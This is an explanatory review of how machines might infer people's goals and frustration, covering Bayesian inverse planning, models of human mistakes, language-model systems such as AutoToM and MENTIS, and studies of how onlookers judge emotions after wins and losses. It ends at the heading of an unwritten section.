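# Can machines infer what people want and what frustrates them? Theory of mind in artificial agents

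## Goals, frustration and theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and feelings to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. People infer these hidden states from behaviour, words and circumstances, mostly without noticing, and psychologists have studied how they do it since the late 1970s. Computer scientists took up the subject because machines increasingly deal with people directly. A self-driving car, for example, has to anticipate what a pedestrian is about to do. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, a review by researchers at Cambridge and Oxford Brookes universities, adds health care as a field where machines will need to infer what people think and want.

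Frustration is especially hard for a machine to infer. A machine can learn, or its designers can tell it, that people have goals and dislike losing. But working out what is frustrating a particular person at a given moment requires knowing a lot about that person, and the machine can't observe most of it.

### The chimpanzee and the bananas

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper on whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to people. They called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them can help predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to get bananas that were out of reach, for example because they hung from the ceiling or a box stood in the way. The trainer paused each tape near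 its end, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution (such as the actor stepping onto a box), and left the room to avoid giving her hints. Sarah chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before moving it.

Every one of those tapes shows a blocked goal, so the founding experiment on theory of mind came close to studying frustration, although it did not test what Sarah thought the actor felt. Her score has more than one possible explanation. Premack and Woodruff could rule out that she matched objects in the photographs to objects on the tape, since every tape contained all the objects. This experiment could not rule out that she was completing a sequence she knew from her own life, or choosing what she herself would have done in the cage. They preferred the explanation that Sarah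 took the actor to want the banana and to know how to get it. A machine that gives right answers about people raises the same doubt, because it too may have reached them without inferring what anyone wants or knows.

The best-known test of theory of mind concerns beliefs. Wimmer and Perner developed it in 1983, and Bloom and German (2000) describe a simpler version from 1985 as the standard one. In this version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look when she returns, and the right answer is the basket. Leslie (1994) reports that children can do this by about age four. Bloom and German point out that failure is hard to interpret, because the child also has to follow a story with two characters and remember both hiding places. Passing shows that the child can distinguish what Sally believes from what is true, but not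 whether the child could tell what Sally wants the marble for or how she will feel when she finds the basket empty.

Researchers have mostly treated theory of mind as a tool for predicting actions, which Ho (2022) finds curious. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) write in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* that it can also help someone understand another person's perspective when no prediction is needed. This second use matters a great deal for frustration, because someone who wants to help needs to know the reason for the bad mood, and a correct guess about the next action may not reveal it.

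### Goals, utility and frustration

A goal is a state of affairs that a person acts to bring about. *Frustration due to failed plan*, a book chapter, describes how AI researchers usually formalise this. They represent the world as a set of possible states. An agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, has one of these states as its goal and plans a sequence of actions to reach it. Planning is difficult because the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with each step. With two options at every step, there are more than a billion possible sequences of thirty steps. Plans therefore fail, and the chapter gives this difficulty as one reason why frustration exists. Goals can also serve other goals. Someone may want a job to get food or status, so there can be several correct answers to what a person wants.

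Utility, which AI researchers often call reward, is a number that says how much an agent values an outcome. A chess tournament awards one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. A player's own utilities can look quite different. Someone facing a much stronger opponent may value a draw almost as highly as a win, and a father playing his six-year-old may prefer to lose. (Many people also give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which economists call loss aversion.)

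The word "frustration" has had two meanings. Psychologists who proposed a hypothesis about aggression in 1939 used it for an event, interference with a goal that someone wanted and expected to reach. *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989) re-examines that proposal. Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023), in *Frustration*, describe how later work used the word for the bad feeling that the event causes. A machine that reads people tries to infer frustration in this second sense, the unpleasant state that arises when something blocks a goal a person is pursuing. The source of the frustration is that goal together with whatever blocks it.

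Expectation is an important part of the 1939 idea. A beginner who never thought she could beat a grandmaster has little reason to feel frustrated when she loses. The stakes also matter. Hertzum and Hornbæk had 234 people record every frustrating episode during an hour at their own computers. Their frustration was stronger when the task was more important and when the episode took more time. Experience with computers made no difference.

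### From a situation to a feeling, and back

Between an event and a feeling comes appraisal, a person's evaluation of the event against their own goals and expectations. The emotion follows from that evaluation, which is why one result can please one player and upset another. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, set out the chain that ordinary people seem to have in mind when they reason about feelings:

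situation, goals and beliefs → appraisal → feeling → expression and action

The action changes the situation, and the chain starts again. An observer can often see what happened and how the person's face, voice and hands responded, but the goals, beliefs, appraisal and feeling stay hidden. Ong and colleagues present this as a model of what people believe about emotions, which may differ from how emotions work, but it resembles the scientific picture. According to Scherer (2018), theorists largely agree that an episode of emotion includes appraisal, preparation for action, bodily responses, expression and a subjective feeling.

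Observers can reason forwards along the chain. In an example from Ong and colleagues, Bob hears that Sally has had a glowing performance review. He knows she wants a promotion, so he expects her to be pleased. If he thinks she did not anticipate the review, he also expects her to be surprised. He can be wrong if he judges the event by things that matter in his own culture but not in hers, or if he is mistaken about what she wanted or already knew.

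Reasoning backwards, from a feeling to its cause, is what the search for a source of frustration requires. Suppose a friend looks sad. A failed exam is a likely cause if she is a student and an unlikely one if she graduated years ago. If she is sobbing uncontrollably, something worse than an exam has probably happened. So two considerations count: how probable the event was to begin with, and how probable it is that such an event would produce this much sadness. Bayes' rule combines them by multiplication. The probability of a cause, given the evidence, is proportional to the probability of the evidence if that cause were real, times the probability of the cause before the evidence came in. With *o* for the outcome that someone experienced and *e* for the emotion they show:

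P(*o* | *e*) ∝ P(*e* | *o*) × P(*o*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the product for each candidate cause by the sum of all the products gives probabilities that add up to one. Ong and colleagues found that this rule accurately predicted how people guessed the unseen result of a gamble from the gambler's emotions. Unlike a gamble, daily life has no short, known list of possible results, and they name as an open problem which causes people consider and how probable they think each one is.

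### A closed chess app

A woman loses a game of chess on her phone and closes the app. Three questions about her differ greatly in difficulty.

People generally have goals and dislike losing. Ong and colleagues note in their review that even toddlers understand that a sad face can reflect a thwarted goal. A programmer can write the rule that people dislike losing into a machine in a few lines of code, but it applies to everyone who loses a game, so the machine can't use it to learn anything specific about a particular person.

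Inferring whether a player is frustrated now requires evidence about that particular player. Closing the app is poor evidence, because contented players close it too.

Which blocked goal is the source? Here the candidates multiply:

| What she wanted | What got in the way |
|---|---|
| To win the game | Her opponent played better |
| To get her rating back above 1,500 tonight | The defeat cost her points |
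| To play a game she could be proud of | Her own blunder, in a position she was winning |
| To have a fair contest | Her suspicion that the opponent used a chess program |
| To play the move she had chosen | The app registered the wrong square |
| To stop thinking about a quarrel at work | The game failed to distract her |
| To fill the time until her stop | Nothing: she enjoyed the game, and the bus arrived |

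An example with invented numbers and only three explanations shows how Bayes' rule handles such a list. Suppose that, before she closes the app, the probability is 50 per cent that she was outplayed and minded it, 10 per cent that the app misread her move, and 40 per cent that her bus reached her stop. Suppose also that the probability of her closing the app at once is 30 per cent in the first case, 60 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the third. Multiplying the two probabilities for each case gives 0.15, 0.06 and 0.36. Dividing each product by their sum gives 26 per cent for the lost game, 11 per cent for the faulty app and 63 per cent for the bus, so the most likely explanation involves no frustration.

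Suppose she also sent the developers a complaint just before she closed the app. If the chance of a complaint is 30 in 100 when the app misread her move, 1 in 100 when her opponent outplayed her and 1 in 1,000 when her bus came, the probability that the app was at fault rises from 11 per cent to about 91. One specific piece of evidence can change the estimate more than general knowledge about losing. But no evidence could have led to the quarrel at work, because it was not among the three candidate explanations. Behaviour alone may also fail to separate what a person prefers from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it.

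A label for the chess player's mood would not show what frustrates her either. Ong and colleagues compare three descriptions of a man called John: he is angry, he is angry at a bad result, and he is angry at the unfair process that led to the result. A system that outputs only "angry" gives all three the same label, although they call for different responses. Ong and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the Bayesian models then in use could not represent what an emotion is about, and they expected this to be among the hardest problems in the field. In the chess player's case, too, "frustrated" fits six of the seven rows in the table, but the developers can repair the app in only one of those six.

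### What to check an answer against

To measure how well a machine makes these inferences, researchers need ground truth, which is a record to score them against, such as a person's own report or an observer's label. The server's log records the result of the chess game, and the author of the Sally and Anne story decides what Sally saw. A feeling has no comparable record. Sensors can detect a racing heart and a camera can detect a frown, but Scherer lists both as components of an emotion separate from the feeling itself. Faces can mislead even people. Ong and colleagues cite findings that intense joy and intense distress can look much alike, and that observers from different cultures read the same face differently.

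The remaining option is to ask people whether they are frustrated. Hertzum and Hornbæk let their 234 participants decide for themselves what counted as frustrating, and the median episode scored 7 on a nine-point scale. This leaves the judgment to the person who has the feeling, but one participant's 7 may not match another's. In an earlier study that they describe, students first logged their own episodes and then observed other people using computers. The students asked these people to think aloud, and asked them directly when it was unclear whether they were frustrated, so the observers' labels also relied partly on self-report.

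Instructions can also affect what people report. The students had to report at least three frustrating episodes, and about half of the time was lost to frustration, both in their own logs and in those of the people they watched. Hertzum and Hornbæk suspected that this requirement inflated the count, so they dropped it and found that between 11 and 20 per cent of the time was lost. The requirement probably does not explain the whole difference, since an earlier study of 50 professionals found 44 per cent, apparently without any such minimum. Computers may also have improved in the meantime. Self-reports are probably even less reliable about the source of a frustration, since a person can be certain that she is annoyed but wrong about the reason.

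### What a model of another mind lets others see

Inferring a person's goal or feeling relies on some model of that person. The accessible part of the model is what its owner can state or an outsider can read off directly. The rest is inaccessible, and people's models of each other have both parts. Van der Meulen and colleagues draw on developmental psychology for the view that human theory of mind involves at least two mechanisms, one for quick subconscious judgements and one for slow, explicit reasoning. A friend of the chess player might say, "She can't stand losing to her brother," which anyone can dispute. But the friend may be unable to say what made her look up at that moment, perhaps something in the way the phone hit the table.

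How much of a machine's reasoning people can inspect depends on how it was built. A program that applies Bayes' rule to a written list of goals has assumptions that people can read, so a critic can point out that the list omits something relevant, such as a quarrel at work. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal numerical settings. People can read its output, such as "she seems frustrated", but the settings that produced it have no labels. A model that anyone can read may still be wrong about a person when an opaque one is right.

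An observer often cannot tell from behaviour which kind of process is at work. Van der Meulen and colleagues give the example of someone who opens a door for a colleague. He may have considered what she wants, or he may do it out of habit, and neither she nor a bystander can see the difference. Their example from computing is Maia, a chess program that learned from the games of human players. In positions that offer several sensible choices, it predicts a person's next move about half the time without explicitly representing what the player is thinking.

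## Inferring what a person wants from where they walk

Where people go is often good evidence of what they want. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) built a model that uses a student's path across a campus to infer which lunch he wanted and what he believed when he set out. They stated all of the model's assumptions, so readers can see how it derives a goal from movement and how much the researchers had to specify beforehand.

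### The student and the food trucks

The student is a small triangle on a map. Three trucks sell lunch, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but the university has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. When the student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the Lebanese truck in the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

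Sixteen people rated this path. On average, they judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The rule that people want whatever they walk towards would miss this preference for Mexican food, because that truck appears nowhere on the map. His goal is also blocked at the end of the detour, but the model has no variable for how he feels when he turns the corner.

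Baker and colleagues made 78 short animations by varying the trucks on campus, the shape of the building, the student's starting point and his route. They left five out of the analysis because no rational student would have taken those routes. For each animation, participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

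### Inverse planning step by step

Planning starts with desires and beliefs and produces actions. Inverse planning works backward from observed actions to the desires and beliefs that would have led a planner to take them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as a model of how people make sense of what others do.

The food-truck model begins with a list of candidate mental states for the student. Each combines desires (a utility for eating at each of the three trucks) with initial beliefs (a probability for each thing that might be in the far spot). Before the student moves, all the candidates are about equally probable.

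The model also needs a planner, the rule by which an agent turns preferences into actions. For each candidate, the planner works out what a student with those desires and beliefs would do. He sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and weighs the food against the walk, since every step costs him a little utility. He usually takes the best available action but sometimes takes a worse one:

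P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

Expected utility is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and exp is the exponential function. The number β sets how reliably the student chooses the action with the highest expected utility. At zero he moves at random, and at large values he almost always chooses that action. Baker and colleagues set β to 2.5, the value that best fit their participants' ratings. At that value, a student choosing between two actions takes the better one about 80 per cent of the time if its expected utility is 0.55 higher.

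Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the whole path under one candidate, which statisticians call its likelihood. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the probability that the candidate had at the start:

P(desires, beliefs | path) ∝ P(path | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

In an invented example, there are only two trucks, K and L, and the student is equally likely to want either. The probability that he steps towards K is 0.8 if he wants K and 0.3 if he wants L. The second number is above zero because he may take a roundabout route or choose badly. After one step towards K, multiplying each starting probability by the probability of that step gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for K and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for L. Dividing 0.40 by the sum, 0.55, gives a probability of about 0.73 that he wants K. After a second step towards K, the products are 0.32 and 0.045,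 and the probability rises to about 0.88. If he then steps away from K, it falls to about 0.67.

This example leaves out beliefs, which matter once the student goes to look behind the building. Suppose that each of the three foods is equally likely to be his favourite, and that he thinks the far spot may hold the Lebanese or the Mexican truck. The other numbers in this table are invented too:

| His favourite | Chance that he walks past the Korean truck and round the building | Chance that he turns back on seeing the Lebanese truck | Product | Probability after the whole path |
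|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Lebanese | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 5% |
| Mexican | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 83% |

When he has only walked round the building, the model gives a 47 per cent probability that he wants Lebanese food and the same for Mexican. These probabilities diverge when he turns back. The inference works only because the model tracks what he could see and when.

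### How closely the model matched people

Baker and colleagues measured the fit with correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together. They also tested three simpler models on the same 73 animations:

| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 |
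| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| No mental states, only weights for the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second and third models show what the assumptions contribute. If the student already knows what is behind the building, his walk can't reveal what he hoped to find there. And a long detour doesn't show that he wanted something badly if walking takes no effort.

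The last row is a bigger problem for inverse planning, because a movement formula with no mental states predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues reply that the formula's predictions fall into two clusters and barely vary within them. The formula also needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and it did worst on desires. A second experiment supports inverse planning better. The researchers told 176 people which of three food carts a student preferred, without showing them the carts, and asked them to infer where each cart stood from his search alone. Full inverse planning correlated with the answers at 0.91 and the movement formula at 0.61, even after the researchers fitted new weights for the formula.

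The desire score in the first experiment is less impressive than 73 animations might suggest, because it reflects only about seven different situations. The animations fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back, and people's desire ratings hardly differed within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual animations had almost no relation to the desire ratings.

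A bigger limitation is that all these scores compare the model's judgements with those of onlookers. The student is a triangle with no real food preferences, so nobody could check whether the onlookers were right. A correlation of 0.91 means that the model reaches roughly the same conclusions as people, including any mistakes they share. Baker and colleagues accept that people may credit others with rational planning even in situations where people plan badly. They suggest that walking to food is a favourable case, since people may well plan such trips efficiently, while chess is much less favourable.

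### Wanting to win and playing well

A model that assumes people rarely make mistakes gives strange results when someone makes one. In the first section's example, a woman blundered in a chess game that she was winning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability that she wanted to win was 95 per cent before the blunder, and that someone trying to lose would play this move half the time. If the model assumes that a player who wants to win blunders like this once in a hundred moves, the probability that she wants to win falls to about 28 per cent. If it assumes once in five moves, the probability falls only to about 88 per cent.

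Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, built a model that allows for people's mistakes. They point out that earlier models mostly treated mistakes as random noise in single actions, and so could not explain how someone locks herself out of her house or loses at chess. Their agent can go wrong in three ways. It can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone misspells a word. It can plan only a few steps ahead, carry out that partial plan and get stuck. It can also accidentally take an action it hadn't planned. They cite evidence that 18-month-old infants already seem to allow for errors when they infer what someone is trying to do, and then offer help.

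In their first experiment, an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one animation, the agent uses a key on the first door on the way to the red gem without collecting the two other keys, and gets stuck at a second door. The 18 participants recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although the agent could no longer reach it. The new model did the same. An older model, whose planner looks to the end of every route, shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, because that was now the only one the agent could reach without a key. In effect, it counted the failure as evidence that the agent had never wanted the red gem. This is a serious mistake for a model meant to find sources of frustration, because it rules out the blocked goal just when the agent is blocked.

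The second experiment used lettered blocks, which the agent stacked to spell one of five words. When the blocks read "paer", people and the new model both inferred that the agent meant "pear", while the older model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there. Across the 16 animations in each task, the new model's answers correlated with people's at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words. Models that allowed only for slips did slightly better than the new model on maze paths that contained only slips, and the older model also did well with the blocks when a bad plan added only one or two moves.

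Alanqary and colleagues also asked participants whether they had noticed a mistake and what it was. When there was a mistake, 81 per cent noticed it in the maze and 70 per cent with the blocks, but with the blocks they correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. People can apparently allow for an error when they infer a goal without being able to say what went wrong. The model's allowance for error is much easier to inspect, because it consists of a few numbers, such as the chance of a slip. But the researchers chose those numbers to match the participants' answers, so the numbers reflect how well onlookers expect a player to plan, and a real player may plan much better or worse. Her moves alone may not show how well she plans, since a weak player trying to win and a strong player trying to lose can make the same moves.

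### Networks that learn to predict people

Writing a planner by hand is laborious, and computing its best actions soon becomes impractical in large environments. In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, on records of agents' behaviour. The network learned whatever regularities helped it predict behaviour, so nobody had to specify how an agent plans. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes ToMnet as the start of this approach and reports that its predictions generalised across agents.

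The disadvantage is that a network's internal settings have no labels. In the food-truck model, a researcher can change one belief, for example so that the student knows the Mexican truck has not come, and recompute the path. Researchers can't do this with an ordinary learned observer, and have to work out afterwards what its internal activity represents. The design in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* is meant to avoid this problem by training the network to output beliefs, desires and intentions separately, so that researchers can read and change them. This training requires correct labels for those states, which are easy to supply for a simulated agent, whose programmer chose its goal, but much harder to supply for a person.

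The two approaches can also work together. Baker and colleagues suggested that neural networks might learn to give quick, approximate answers to routine inverse planning problems. The slow calculation would still define what a good answer is.

### Who supplies the list of goals

The food-truck model assumed that the student wanted lunch. Its designers gave it three trucks, and it estimated how much he liked each one. If he had gone round the building to smoke a cigarette, or to avoid a colleague in the Korean queue, the model would still have reported some combination of preferences for Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. As with the quarrel at work in the chess example, the model can't infer a goal that isn't on its list, however confident the result looks.

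Alanqary and colleagues say that they assume a fixed set of possible goals and leave aside how people come up with such a set. Their participants were also given the options, either three gems or five words. This may be reasonable for a maze, but when someone is upset, thinking of the right candidate cause may be most of the difficulty.

Language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants, offer a way to fill the gap because they are trained on enormous amounts of text and can suggest plausible goals for almost any situation. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one for nearly every step of inverse planning. Given a story and a question, the language model identifies what happened and which hidden states matter, such as a goal or a belief. It then suggests a few possible values for each state and discards the unlikely ones. It also estimates probabilities, such as how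 likely someone with a given goal and belief would be to act as the character did. AutoToM uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates.

The system starts with as few hidden states as possible. It scores each version of its model like this:

score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of hidden states)

The number α is a small penalty for complexity. If the score is too low, the system adds another state or looks at an earlier moment in the story. In one story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them for a customer. The system has to infer whether she believes they are fresh. AutoToM's first model covered the roses, what she had observed and what she believed, and gave a probability of 0.50. The system then added her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet and reaches for these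 roses probably believes they are fresh.

AutoToM scored 80.9 per cent across five sets of test questions. GPT-4o, the OpenAI language model that carried out its steps, scored 63.4 per cent when it answered directly. When the researchers specified AutoToM's hidden states by hand, it scored 82.7 per cent, so choosing the states automatically lowered accuracy only slightly. AutoToM's advantage over language models working alone varied widely between question sets. On questions about long scenes that combined video and text, it scored 75.5 per cent against GPT-4o's 44.0. On a set of short stories like Kavya's, it scored 86.9 per cent, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 86.3 without inverse planning.

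Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes suggests hypotheses unrelated to the question, especially when it is unclear what a mental state refers to. It also estimates probabilities badly when several hypotheses are similar, and it can overlook a mental state that matters. These failures would be serious in a search for the cause of someone's frustration, where the candidates are often similar ("she lost", "she lost to a weaker player", "she lost a game she was winning"). Kavya's story is also easier than it looks, because the question names the two possible beliefs, so the system only had to weigh them.

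In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-the-fly*, a model that handles both text and images writes a formal description of the person and the surroundings, and a conventional inverse planner calculates the probabilities. This should make the calculation easier to check, though the planner still depends on a correct description. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot builds something with a person whose target design it can't see. For each candidate design, a language model predicts what the person would do, and a second step compares the predictions with what the person did. This follows the logic of the food-truck model, but uses the language model's predictions about people instead of a calculated best plan.

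### Predicting decisions with newer models

GPT-4o is old by now, and better language models might need less scaffolding. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 448 invented scenes told in text, pictures or video. For each scene, the model had to choose which of six actions a character would most likely take next. Fei and Zhao's system, MENTIS, first has the language model describe the scene, including what each person believes, wants and feels. It then works out what the character can know, predicts the consequences of all six actions and scores them. If someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away, the system should predict that she will go to where she left it.

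Unlike the food-truck model, this system does not keep a probability for each rival explanation. The language model writes one description of the characters' goals and beliefs and reasons from it to an action. If that description leaves out what a character wants, no later step is designed to recover it.

Fei and Zhao scored the answers with F1, a measure of accuracy that goes up to 100. On average, the eight models scored 63.3 when they answered directly, 74.6 when they reasoned first, and 77.9 when they answered six times and took the majority. MENTIS raised the average to 87.9, and people scored 98.5. The system's score fell to 75.8 when the researchers removed everything mental from it, and to 71.4 when they removed the physical details. Stronger models gained less from MENTIS. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 21.1 points over its direct answers, and the much older GPT-4.1 improved by 28.0. Imagining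 six futures may take more computation than answering six times, so some of the advantage over the majority vote could come from the extra computation.

MENTIS helped most with scenes between people. These were GPT-5.6 Sol's weakest category when it answered directly, with a score of 66.5, and its strongest with MENTIS, at 92.9. To find the source of the remaining errors, Fei and Zhao replaced parts of the system's output with answers that annotators had written. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score rose from 90.7 to 93.5 with a correct description of the scene, and to 94.2 with correct consequences for each action. Predicting consequences was therefore a slightly bigger problem than describing what people currently thought and wanted, at least in short scenes written to contain the necessary clues.

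Choosing the correct action does not prove that the goals in the description were correct. But MENTIS records each description so a reader can check it, and Fei and Zhao argue that people should be able to see and correct what such a system assumes about them. In tutoring, they note, the same wrong answer can come from a missing concept, low confidence, inattention or frustration, and these causes call for different responses. Their test did not require a model to tell these causes apart in a real pupil. All the characters were fictional, and the dataset supplied the six actions for every scene.

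## Predicting how people feel when they win or lose

Someone who knows what a person wants can roughly guess how she will feel about a result. A better guess also requires knowing what she expected and, if other people were involved, what she thinks of their behaviour. The food-truck model did not cover feelings, but two studies of games do. In the first, players only spin a wheel, so an observer can safely assume they want more money. In the second, players decide whether to share a prize or try to take it all, and the observer has to work out their motives first. Both studies model what onlookers think the players feel, which may differ from what the players really feel.

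### The same sixty dollars

Suppose two people each win 60 dollars on a prize wheel. The first person's wheel pays 40 dollars on average and the second's pays 80. The prediction error is the outcome a person got minus the outcome they expected, so it is +20 for the first player and −20 for the second. If shortfalls count double, the same prize is worth +20 to the first player and −40 to the second.

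Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, tested whether onlookers reason in this way. They showed 100 people online stick figures who each spun a wheel with three possible prizes. After each spin, the participants rated how happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted, content and disappointed the player felt, on nine-point scales. The study used 18 wheels and 50 combinations of wheel and result. The researchers designed the wheels so that the amount won was only weakly related to the wheel's average, which let them separate the effects of the two.

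They started with seven features that might affect the ratings. These included how far the player fell short of the top prize, how unlikely his result was, and how close the pointer stopped to another prize. Only three features mattered for most emotions:

rating = baseline + *a* × amount won + *b* × prediction error + *c* × |prediction error|

The vertical bars mean the size of the error without its sign. This term lets a dollar below expectation have a different effect from a dollar above it. For happiness, the baseline was 4.515 and the three weights were 0.0386, 0.0350 and −0.0177.

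With these weights, the formula gives a happiness of about 7.2 for the player with the 40-dollar wheel and about 5.8 for the player with the 80-dollar wheel. The corresponding formulas give 2.5 and 4.3 for disappointment, and 1.5 and 2.5 for anger. So onlookers would expect the second player to be less happy than the first but still fairly happy, since he won 60 dollars. The invented score of −40 does not show this remaining happiness.

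The weights also show how each emotion changes when two players win the same amount on wheels with different averages:

| Emotion | Effect of winning 10 dollars more than the average | Effect of winning 10 dollars less than the average |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +0.17 | −0.53 |
| Disappointment | −0.22 | +0.66 |
| Anger | +0.02 | +0.52 |
| Sadness | +0.05 | +0.49 |
| Surprise | +0.49 | +0.25 |

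Frustration was not among the eight emotions. Anger and disappointment are probably the closest, and onlookers expected both to rise when a player won less than his wheel's average.

The ratings may not show much about which unpleasant emotion a player felt, however. Ong and colleagues found that a single dimension, running from bad to good, accounted for 59 per cent of the variation across all eight scales, and a second, roughly the intensity of the feeling, accounted for another 16 per cent. The first dimension correlated strongly with the prediction error (0.74). Observers of a prize wheel have little reason to distinguish anger from sadness, because nobody is to blame for the result. The researchers acknowledge that the game may limit the range of emotions people attribute to players.

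Near misses had a small effect, which appeared only when the researchers combined data from three experiments with 690 participants. When a player won 60 dollars on a wheel with prizes of 25, 60 and 100 dollars, stopping just short of the 100-dollar section lowered the player's expected happiness by 0.13 points, about as much as winning two dollars less.

### How much worse a disappointment is

Loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to losses than to equal gains, is part of prospect theory. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed this theory to explain how people choose between risky options. It holds that people judge results against a reference point, such as what they expected. Someone who weights losses twice as heavily as gains would turn down a coin toss that wins or loses 100 dollars, and would accept only if the possible win were more than 200 dollars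 while the possible loss stayed at 100.

Ong and colleagues conclude that onlookers attribute loss aversion to other people without being told to. In the table above, falling short by ten dollars changes happiness about three times as much as exceeding the average by ten. But that comparison holds the amount won constant and changes the wheel. On a single wheel, a player who falls ten dollars short also takes home ten dollars less. Counting both effects, the shortfall lowers his expected happiness by about 0.9 points and the equivalent excess raises it by about 0.6, a ratio of only 1.6. With the combined data from the three experiments, the two ratios fall to about 2.4 and 1.5. In all four ratios, falling short matters more than exceeding the average, but a programmer who wants to give a machine one number for how much people dislike losing must choose among them.

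Every prize in this experiment was zero or more, so nobody lost money, and a "loss" was only a prize below the wheel's average. Onlookers might weight a real loss of 20 dollars quite differently.

The formula also uses the same weights for everyone, although it allows each participant a personal baseline because some people give higher ratings in general. An average weight can be a poor guide to any one person. Suppose that half of all players weight shortfalls the same as gains and the other half weight them three times as much. The average weight is two, so a model using that average would assign the 60 dollars from the second wheel a value of −40 for everyone, when the right values are −20 for half the players and −60 for the rest. Both groups dislike losing, but predicting how a given player feels would require knowing which group that player belongs to, and a single spin won't reveal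 that.

### What babies expect

Some understanding of how success and failure affect people seems to develop before speech. In *Preverbal infants identify emotional reactions that are incongruent with goal outcomes*, Skerry and Spelke (2014) showed animations to 64 infants, half aged eight months and half aged ten months. A circle with a face repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a grey mat. On its last attempt, it either reached the mat or hit the barrier and tumbled back, and then it either smiled and giggled or frowned and cried. The researchers measured how long the infants watched each reaction, because infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect.

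The infants looked for 13.8 seconds on average when the reaction did not fit the result and 11.7 seconds when it did. Most of this difference came from successful attempts, where they looked longer if the circle then cried. After a failure, they did not look reliably longer at a happy circle than at an unhappy one. However, the effect did not differ reliably between successes and failures, so there may still be a weaker effect after failure. The experiment is good evidence that infants find crying odd after a success, but much weaker evidence that they expect a negative reaction after a failure.

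Adults did have that expectation. Skerry and Spelke asked 72 adults to rate, on a seven-point scale, how strange each reaction was. They rated giggling after a failure the strangest, at 5.7, and crying after a failure the least strange, at 3.1.

### Combining the result with a face

An observer often knows the result and can also see the player's face. To combine the two, Ong and colleagues used Bayes' rule. They assumed that the result causes the emotion and that the emotion causes the expression, which gives this formula for an emotion *e*, an outcome *o* and a face *f*:

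P(*e* | *o*, *f*) ∝ P(*e* | *o*) × P(*e* | *f*) / P(*e*)

The two probabilities on the right each include how common the emotion is, so the formula divides by P(*e*) to avoid counting it twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of players are disappointed. The result alone makes disappointment 70 per cent likely for this player, and his face alone makes it 60 per cent likely. The calculation gives 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.4 for disappointment and 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.17 for its absence. Dividing 1.4 by the sum of the two results gives a probability of 89 per cent. This is higher than either clue gave alone because both clues make disappointment more likely than the initial 30 per cent.

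This model predicted people's judgements better than models in which observers rely only on the face or only on the situation. It also worked when the researchers replaced the face with something the player said. In these experiments, people were less certain what a player felt when the clues were negative than when they were positive, so a machine that looks for frustration has to work with the clues that even people find more ambiguous.

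A person's facial expression may not be a fully independent check on a prediction of how they feel. Houlihan (2022), in a doctoral thesis on a televised game, reports that people use their ideas about what someone is likely to feel to interpret that person's expression. An observer who expects a loser to be upset may therefore see signs of it in a face that shows very little.

### Split or steal

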